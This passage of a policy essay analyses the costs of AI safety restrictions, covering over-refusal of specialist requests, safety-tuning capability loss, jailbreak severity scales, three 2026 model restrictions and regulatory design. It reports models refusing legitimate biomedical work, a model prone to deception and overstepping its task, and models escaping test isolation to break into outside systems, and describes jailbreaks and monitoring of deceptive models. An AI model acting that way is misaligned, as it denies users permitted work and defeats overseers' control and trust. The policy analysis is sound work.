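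Outsiders have trouble repeating these comparisons because they need access to the less restricted model. Some couldn't properly test even the public version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. When Claude Code switched models during other evaluations, it recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

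Anthropic still releases Fable and Mythos in pairs, so it can publish this measurement each time. Other providers could publish it too by switching off their classifiers for a test run.

### General ability before and after safety training

Fable and Mythos share the same trained parameters, so comparing them can't reveal damage that happened during training. Teaching a model to refuse weapons questions might also make it slightly worse at algebra or at reading a contract. Researchers call this the safety tax:

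safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The tester gives both versions ordinary tests with no dangerous content. Okonkwo and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which researchers found that safety tuning had lowered GPT-4's score on medical exam questions by three to five points. This drop is about as large as the Terminal-Bench gap, and no fallback can recover it, because the user sees a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

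The GPT-4 figure is old and covers only one model, so it may not carry over to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Safety training could affect these models more, for example if training on many short refusals shortens the model's reasoning, or less, if the extra steps help the model identify an alarming question as harmless. A provider has to measure the effect on its own model.

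Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because models usually learn to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse requests in overlapping stages. The fairest test would continue training two copies of the same model on the same amount of data, with safety examples included for only one of them. This is expensive for a leading model. Testing the effect of filtering the training data is even more expensive, because the provider has to train a second model from the beginning on unfiltered data.

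Some companies already have a cheaper substitute. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, to find out how dangerous the models could be. If it also ran that version on ordinary tests of mathematics, law and medicine and published the results next to those of the finished model, outsiders could roughly estimate how much capability the safeguards remove.

### How "under 5% of sessions" can hide a blocked specialty

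Anthropic's launch figure, that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the refusal rates of up to 99.4% in the biomedical study can both be right, mainly because the first is an average over all users. Suppose that 2% of sessions come from biologists, and that the safeguards trigger in 95% of those sessions and 1% of all others. The average is then 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.9%. An average below 5% is compatible with a total block on any group that makes up less than 5% of sessions, and specialists in childhood metabolic disease make up far less than that.

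The tests also contain a different mix of questions from everyday use. Every question in RareBench is about rare diseases, which most people don't ask a chatbot about. Testers who used broader collections of tasks found intermediate fallback rates. The firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions.

The unit of counting matters as well. In one of Anthropic's tests, teams of AI agents rebuilt whole programs from scratch, and a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but fewer than 1% of all turns. If each turn has an independent chance *q* of triggering a safeguard, the chance of at least one trigger in *n* turns is:

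1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1% and 130 turns, this comes to about 73%. A provider could truthfully describe such a safeguard as affecting 1% of turns or nearly three-quarters of projects. The first figure is closer to the user's experience if the fallback model completes the turn and hands back the work, but the second matters more to the user if a refusal ends the project.

The 5% figure counts all interventions, including correct ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also doesn't measure lost capability, because it doesn't show how much worse the fallback answers were.

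### What a provider should report

Campbell and colleagues propose that safety evaluations include false positives in authorised work, the effect on the user's task, and whether a model takes authorisation into account. Together with the problems described above, this suggests a minimum set of figures for each model:

- **False positives by specialty.** The provider should report the rate separately for fields such as clinical medicine, virology and incident response, and state who judged the requests to be harmless.
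- **Missed harmful requests.** This rate should come from the same version on the same date. Otherwise the provider could reduce false positives by weakening the safeguard, and nobody outside would notice.
- **Task scores with and without the fallback.** The provider should add the fallback model's own score on the refused questions, including questions that are hard for it.
- **The same model with safeguards on and off.** The result needs a margin of error and a breakdown by task.
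- **Partial and evasive answers.** The provider should count these separately from refusals and full answers.
- **The conditions of the test.** These include the date, the standing instructions, the route of access, and whether a rate refers to turns, requests or sessions.

None of this would be very expensive for a company that already runs dozens of tests before each release. The specialty figures need the most care, since detailed data on what a safeguard blocks could also help an attacker find what it doesn't block. Publishing only the rates for whole fields, without the questions, would carry little of that risk.

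Even the full set would leave out the losses that matter most to society. None of these studies measures how long a safeguard delays research projects or how many it stops. A laboratory that loses an afternoon to refusals may have as many blocked requests as one that abandons a vaccine candidate. Usage records don't show which scientists gave up on a model after the first week, and the measured refusal rate falls as they leave. The records also don't show who moved to a more permissive model with weaker protection against misuse.

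If more qualified laboratories applied for trusted access than a provider had places for, the provider could measure some of this loss by admitting them in random order and comparing how quickly the early and late groups finished their experiments. The difference, in weeks of work, would be a first estimate of *C*, the loss caused by a wrong block.

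## Deciding whether to restrict a whole model

A provider or a government can also restrict a whole model by not releasing it, limiting it to chosen organisations or taking it off the market. Legitimate users lose far more from such a restriction than from a classifier. Whoever decides should therefore compare the restriction with the best narrower measure available, not with doing nothing.

The case for restricting a whole model depends mostly on how badly the narrower measures would work. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the classifier at its middle threshold stopped 99 of the 100 and blocked 10,000 harmless requests. Withdrawing the model would stop the one that got through, but it would also block the remaining 989,900 harmless requests. If attackers found a way around the classifier and it stopped none of their requests, withdrawal would block the same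 989,900 harmless requests but stop 100 harmful ones. That is about 9,900 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped, which is still a high ratio but a hundred times lower than when the classifier worked.

### When narrower measures fail

Sometimes a dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, is also the one people want, but a provider can still often separate its harmful uses from its ordinary ones. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as exploit development, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. Anthropic aims to block the first two categories and much of the third, but not the fourth. Overlap between dangerous and ordinary use is therefore usually a reason to restrict a subject rather than the whole model. The exceptions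 are when a filter would have to cover most of what the model does, or when the provider plans to publish the parameters and so can't rely on a filter.

A provider may also have a filter without knowing whether it works. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. No amount of testing can prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, so a provider could withhold a model forever by saying that its safeguards need more testing. The need for more testing is a much better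 reason to withhold a model if the provider announces in advance which tests the safeguards have to pass.

Topic filters are designed for dangers that start with the user's request, so they are least useful when the fault lies in the model's own conduct. A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions might do so while booking a train ticket, and vetting the users won't help because they have done nothing wrong. The provider can retrain the model or monitor its actions. Monitoring adds computing overhead, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new system. Many customers would accept that overhead if the alternative were no model. But the monitor has to detect deception, and a deceptive model may be good at hiding it. Until the provider has evidence that monitoring works on the fault in question,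 withholding the model is the safer choice.

The last possible reason is a lack of time. If an attack could come within days and a new classifier would take weeks, only a broad measure is available. Officials do have reason to hurry. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that leading models could bypass current cyber defences within months. But months are enough time to build something narrower, since Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier in under three weeks that June. Urgency can justify a short suspension only until the narrower measure is ready, so an emergency order needs an expiry date or a stated condition for ending it.

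### What a whole-model restriction costs

The most obvious loss from restricting a whole model is useful work in every field, including fields unrelated to the danger. As with a fallback, users lose only the difference between the withdrawn model and the one they still have. That difference may be small for a student, but for a team that has built a product around the new model's abilities, it could be most of the product's value.

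In cybersecurity, withholding a model can also make the public less safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that advances in AI are giving defenders a possibly temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window". If attackers will soon have a comparable model anyway, defenders who can't use this one lose time they need to repair their systems. Giving vetted defenders early access reduces this loss, though it helps a large bank more than a village clinic. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such access, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

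Malicious users can also move to other models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it costs to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A government that withdraws only one of the well-protected models may therefore drive attackers to a less protected model, if that model is about as good at the dangerous task.

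### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel. Many organisations take much longer to install a fix, so a criminal with the same model could have attacked them in the meantime.

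Two of the reasons above applied. The hacking skill was hard to separate from the programming skill, and Anthropic didn't yet have a filter it trusted. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. Less than three months later, it launched Fable 5 with the broad classifiers.

This is the best designed of the three restrictions, because some defenders could use the model from the start and Anthropic used the delay to build the safeguards that allowed it to end the delay. Its weak point is the release condition, "strong enough", which has no numerical threshold and which Anthropic both set and judged. The restriction also ended only in part, because the public version couldn't be used for most security work.

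### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

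A model that oversteps and then conceals it is worse than one with either fault alone, because it is hard to correct. The problem was more serious in GPT-6.1 Astra because its main selling point was handling tasks without human help, when nobody is watching. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected a major improvement at such tasks. Blocking requests about biology or hacking would have left both faults in place for customers who wanted help with their accounts. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model for short, supervised tasks only, but that would have removed much of the reason to use it instead of GPT-6 Astra.

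Withholding a model from release prevents only the harm that released copies could do. OpenAI describes an earlier incident in which its models, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic makes heavy use of an unreleased model that is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A company that withholds a model because of how the model behaves therefore also has to limit what it can do on the company's own computers.

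Jackson agrees with the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't have been the one to make it. OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving the model, which makes its stated reason more believable, but a company under more financial pressure might decide differently on the same test results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but it would first have to know about the problem, and here the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests before release.

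The public's loss was modest. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a measure that targeted one group of users but restricted everyone.

Within days of the 9 June launch, officials learned of the Amazon researchers' method for getting Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. CNAS writes that several other companies had done something similar, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model.

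On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including American hospitals and banks that the order didn't mention. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

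The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained it. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the government warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The administration also said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. These concerns are serious, but they don't match the scope of the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the government cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, then applied it to nearly all foreign nationals. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

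Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the company also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic then ran the comparison with eight weaker models. All of them, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and at least three, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same flaws.

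If those tests are right, foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere almost everything that the order stopped them from getting through this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself, which is a reason for some caution. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

But the government didn't have these results on 12 June. It had a report from a credible source about a three-day-old model. In April, Anthropic itself had considered the first model in the same family too dangerous for public release. Suspending the new model for a few days while someone checked the finding on weaker models would have been easy to defend. The government could also have asked Anthropic to temporarily send a wider range of cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which would have left the new model available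 to teachers and accountants.

*Doubts about the law.* US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's code or parameters. A Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers. The essay counters that the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. At least one customer sued on 23 June.

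Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes that outsiders didn't know why the government had singled out Anthropic. The secrecy led some people to suspect a political motive, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other companies' models faced the same restriction. Other developers also needed that information because they couldn't tell what would trigger an order against them.

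*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. After 19 days without public access, the outcome was a targeted measure with some extra false positives in ordinary coding.

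| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI | US government |
| Restriction | Selected organisations only | No public release | No foreign nationals; in practice, nobody |
| Stated reason | Hacking ability, with no adequate safeguards | Deception and overstepping in tests | A jailbreak; foreign military intelligence |
| Narrower option at the time | None that Anthropic trusted | Monitoring, or short supervised tasks | A wider cyber block during an investigation |
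| What followed | Fable 5, a public version with broad safeguards, in under three months | A later model in November | Controls lifted after 18 days, with a new classifier |

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how bad the finding was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

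- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

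Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The June finding also gets a zero, since every model Anthropic tested could do the same. On the draft scale it is CJS-0, which calls for routine repair rather than withdrawing a model. If the weaker models had failed, the other criteria would have mattered. Breadth would probably have been modest, because the technique produced only one exploit. Discoverability is harder to judge, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, but if several companies had found it within days, as CNAS reports, criminals might have found it too.

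Anthropic helped to write the scale just after an incident that scores zero on it, which is awkward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the project but object to jailbreaks being graded by the companies that made the models, who have a reason to understate the severity. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs, as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988. Such a body could have run the comparison with weaker models in June, and both sides would have had more reason to trust the result.

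A harder problem is that the baseline moves. Once any widely available model can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in every later model scores zero for added risk. That makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawal would achieve little. But it also allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. To notice it, a regulator would need a second measure that compares models with a baseline from a fixed date.

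The draft also leaves most of the response open. It commits Anthropic to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids. CNAS proposes its own four criteria and a series of escalating responses: fixing the specific jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. Combining the two proposals would give a workable rule, in which a government starts with the lowest step that deals with the jailbreak and cuts off public access only if the jailbreak is critical and the company can't fix it quickly.

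CNAS's "depth" criterion would improve Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out on its own. A technique that fails after one answer is much less useful to someone planning a whole attack.

Neither scale would have helped with the other two cases. In April, Mythos Preview had no adequate safeguards to bypass, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults didn't depend on a user trying to misuse it. A provider needs separate criteria for such cases, such as a maximum rate of deception in specified tests.

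The idea has spread since July. Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed an industry rating system. The system resembles CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's draft. The system is still a proposal, and it doesn't oblige a government to wait for a score before issuing an order.

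## Writing proportionate obligations for providers

A severity scale helps a government match its response to one incident, but drafters of a standing rule have to match duties to dangers in advance, for models nobody has built yet. EU law has a test for this, called proportionality, which drafters anywhere can use.

### The proportionality test

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, in its *Common Provisions*, forbids EU action that goes beyond what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. Courts usually divide this into three questions, which a glossary entry, ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, defines:

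- **Suitability:** can the measure achieve its aim?
- **Necessity:** is it the least restrictive measure available?
- **Balance:** does the benefit exceed the harm that the measure causes?

In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice applied all three to bans on an economic activity. If several measures would work, the legislator must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

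In practice, according to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually ask only whether an EU act is manifestly disproportionate, and apply the stricter test of whether a less restrictive measure was available to national rules. Balance is the least settled part of the test. According to a judicial summary quoted by Immigration Barrister, the Court usually leaves it out of its formula but has often included it when someone argued the point. According to an opinion cited in guidelines from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, balance does matter when a measure interferes with fundamental rights.

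Article 5(4) limits public authorities, not companies. A provider could invoke it against a Commission order to block all biology, but a vaccine researcher couldn't invoke it against a provider that blocks all biology on its own initiative. A drafter who wants providers to choose proportionate safeguards therefore has to write that requirement into the duty itself.

### Applying the test to biological weapons

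Suppose a draft rule reads: "Providers must prevent their models from helping anyone to make a biological weapon."

The rule passes the suitability test if the models it covers give real uplift and safeguards can reduce that uplift, even if they don't stop every attacker. The case for the rule weakens as freely downloadable models learn to do the same tasks. A rule that also dictated the method could fail the test for some models. For instance, filtering the training data holds up poorly in protein models.

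*Necessity.* An obligation to "prevent" harm, read literally, allows no misses, and only a very broad block comes close to meeting it. If the obligation is instead to "reduce to an acceptable level", a narrow classifier becomes a possible alternative. Someone must then show that it protects about as well as the broad block, which requires miss rates for both.

*Balance.* Weighing the harm a rule prevents against the burden it imposes is useful only when the drafter does it for each extension of the rule, because almost any restriction looks justified when compared with an epidemic. Blocking help with failed virus cultures may prevent enough harm to justify the burden on diagnostic laboratories. Extending the block to immunology adds very little protection and denies answers to far more people, including patients and students.

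### Choosing whom the rule covers

California's SB 1047 prompted public debate about this choice. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law about the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

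Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models and too much of what they do. His complaint about small models is a good one for biology, where a small model trained on the right data might be more useful to a weapon maker than a large chatbot. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the safety plans concerned critical harms, not tasks like drafting letters. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that the question was whether large models would make it easier to build a chemical weapon or shut down the electric grid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that regulating use instead means letting developers build unsafe systems and then announcing restrictions that nobody can enforce.

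**Training compute.** The case for basing obligations on training compute is practical. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that compute is fairly easy to define and verify and correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and that using it as the measure spares small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use compute to predict roughly what a new model will be able to do, and prepare, but warns that these predictions depend on a way of training models that may be ending.

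*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of how a training-compute threshold can miss capable models. Shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models improve when they use more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. People can also dispute whether the count should include the computation used to produce artificial training data or spent on a training run that failed and had to restart, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever method keeps it below.

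Over time, a fixed threshold also covers too many models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5–15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's threshold within a few years.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested from a group of experts, concludes that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter, if legislators use it at all. The AI Act partly allows for this approach, since Annex XIII lets the Commission also consider test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the compute threshold.

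**Measured capability** is the trigger that best fits targeted measures, since the provider of a model with no virology knowledge would have no duty about virology. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal standards centre develop a definition that tracks the relevant capabilities as they change. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have an incentive not to look for one. Developers also learn a model's measured capabilities only after training, when it is too late to impose rules on the training data.

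**Company size.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, much as US law regulates banks. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products, and some dangers come from a combination of models. In their example, a developer has both a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, even though the two would fail it together.

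Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their approach. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then not be enough. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar objection to California's law, arguing that small entities can build risky models too.

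The *California Report* warns against generic measures such as headcount, which could miss a company like DeepSeek while catching a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the manufacturer but can still miss a company like DeepSeek. LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore preferred compute combined with other measures in 2025. Thresholds can also change for political reasons. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes made to address opposition.

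Rules on use focus on settings where mistakes hurt people, and they leave developers free to experiment. They can also be very broad. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans or healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business could have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media. Rules on use put the duty on the wrong people when the risk is biological weapons, because a hospital can't control what a model outputs to other users, and someone making a weapon won't comply.

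Three invented cases show how much depends on the trigger:

| Trigger | Large provider whose model has had virology removed | Ten-person firm with a small virus-design model | Hospital using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability in biology | Not covered, if the removal worked | Covered | Not covered |
| Company spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
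| Use | Mostly not covered | Depends on its customers | Covered |

No single row gives a sensible result for biological weapons. It works better to use spending or compute to determine who has to test, and the test results to determine what they have to do. The developer then can't avoid obligations by not testing, and the large provider that removed virology only has to show that the removal worked. The small firm is still not covered unless a regulator can designate it individually.

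### Naming risks or leaving them open

When a rule names a risk, providers know what to build, which also makes a fine easier to defend. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), welcomed the Code's requirement that providers address four specific risks, because no company's safety framework at the time covered them all. Meta's, for example, left out loss of control.

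The case for an open list is that legislators can't foresee every danger in a general-purpose model. Nearly every developer missed one BioTIER theme, which suggests that specialists can't foresee every danger either. But an open-ended duty to *prevent* harm, backed by fines, encourages providers to block whatever looks alarming.

A rule can limit the duty to mitigate to a fixed list of risks while leaving the list open for the duty to look for and report them. The *California Report* recommends a similar approach to incident reporting, starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria have made useful reports hard to find in other fields, and then widening the definition as evidence comes in.

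### Prescribing a technique or an outcome

If a rule names a technique, such as a classifier on every request, an inspector can check compliance quickly and a small firm knows when it has done enough. But techniques become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 were already focusing more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

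An outcome rule sets how safe the result must be. Papadatos points to US aviation, where the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours. He would like explicit limits for AI too, but concedes they are hard to set while the field is so young. For biological weapons, there are fortunately too few accidents to calculate a failure rate. A regulator would have to set the limit on a proxy, such as the share of harmful test requests that get past a model's safeguards, and providers would then tailor their safeguards to the test.

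The EU Code takes a middle course by letting providers set their own measurable limits in advance. CSET sees a benefit in this, because a company can't adjust its risk tolerance just before a launch, but criticises how little the Code requires providers to publish. Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for it. Papadatos mentions a letter from 46 technology chief executives asking for a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

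An outcome rule helps preserve beneficial uses because it lets a provider replace a broad block with a precise one without a change in the law. Principle (f) of the Code similarly recognises alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. But if the rule limits only the harmful uses that a block misses, providers still have a reason to prefer the broad one.

### Fixed duties or duties that rise with capability

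Fixed duties are simple, and a company can plan for them years ahead, but they apply equally to a model that can barely explain cell division and one that can troubleshoot a virus culture.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, sorts developers into tiers, and each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to BillTrack50, the top tier consists of developers with the highest revenue and development spending, which would need ongoing assessment by licensed outside bodies. These tiers are based on company size, whereas the EU Code's risk tiers are based on model capability, which is more closely related to the danger but harder to measure.

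Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where crossing one threshold brings many duties at once, so a company may prefer to stay just below it. Spreading the duties across several smaller thresholds reduces that incentive.

Rules should also allow providers' duties to be reduced. LawAI argues that regulators will in time become confident that some models no longer need special attention, and that laws need a built-in way to update their thresholds, which SB 1047 largely lacked. The Code has one rule of this kind, which ends a provider's duty under the security commitment to protect a model from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. A restriction on a subject could expire similarly, but only for tasks that the downloadable model does equally well.

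### Why punishing only missed harms leads to over-blocking

The earlier formula gave the point at which blocking a request is best for society: when its chance of being harmful exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the loss from a wrong block and *H* the harm from a miss. A provider has its own version. Let *c* be what the provider itself loses from a wrong block and *F* what it expects to lose, in fines, lawsuits and reputation, from a miss. It will block when the chance exceeds

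*c* / (*c* + *F*)

Suppose wrongly blocking a request costs a researcher €10 in wasted time, and missing a harmful one costs society €1 million. The provider should then block a request if the probability that it is harmful exceeds about 1 in 100,000. But if a wrong block costs the provider only 10 cents and a miss costs it €100,000, its own threshold is 1 in a million. It will block some requests that are only a tenth as likely to be harmful as the right threshold requires, even though it pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes.

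Penalties cause over-blocking when a provider bears a larger share of the harm from misses (here 10%) than of the loss from wrong blocks (1%). If a miss instead costs the provider only €1,000, the threshold becomes 1 in 10,000 and the provider blocks too little.

Fines may be too small for that. Papadatos doubted that even 3% of turnover would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation *per day*. Losing the product is a bigger threat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want both a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block releases. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration already regularly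 holds back models based on unspecified criteria. Companies that don't know the criteria will be more cautious than the criteria require.

This account fits the case of Fable 5. Anthropic got the model back on the market after the June order by using a classifier, which produced more false positives in coding.

Customers, by contrast, press providers to loosen safeguards, and Anthropic loosened its own in August and September without any legal duty to do so. This pressure works for programmers and patients because there are many of them. It does much less for specialists in childhood metabolic disease, who are too few for a company to notice losing their subscriptions.

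### Possible corrections

A rule can correct the imbalance by penalizing providers more for wrongly blocking requests or less for missing harmful ones in good faith. The first option is safer because it preserves the incentive to catch harmful requests.

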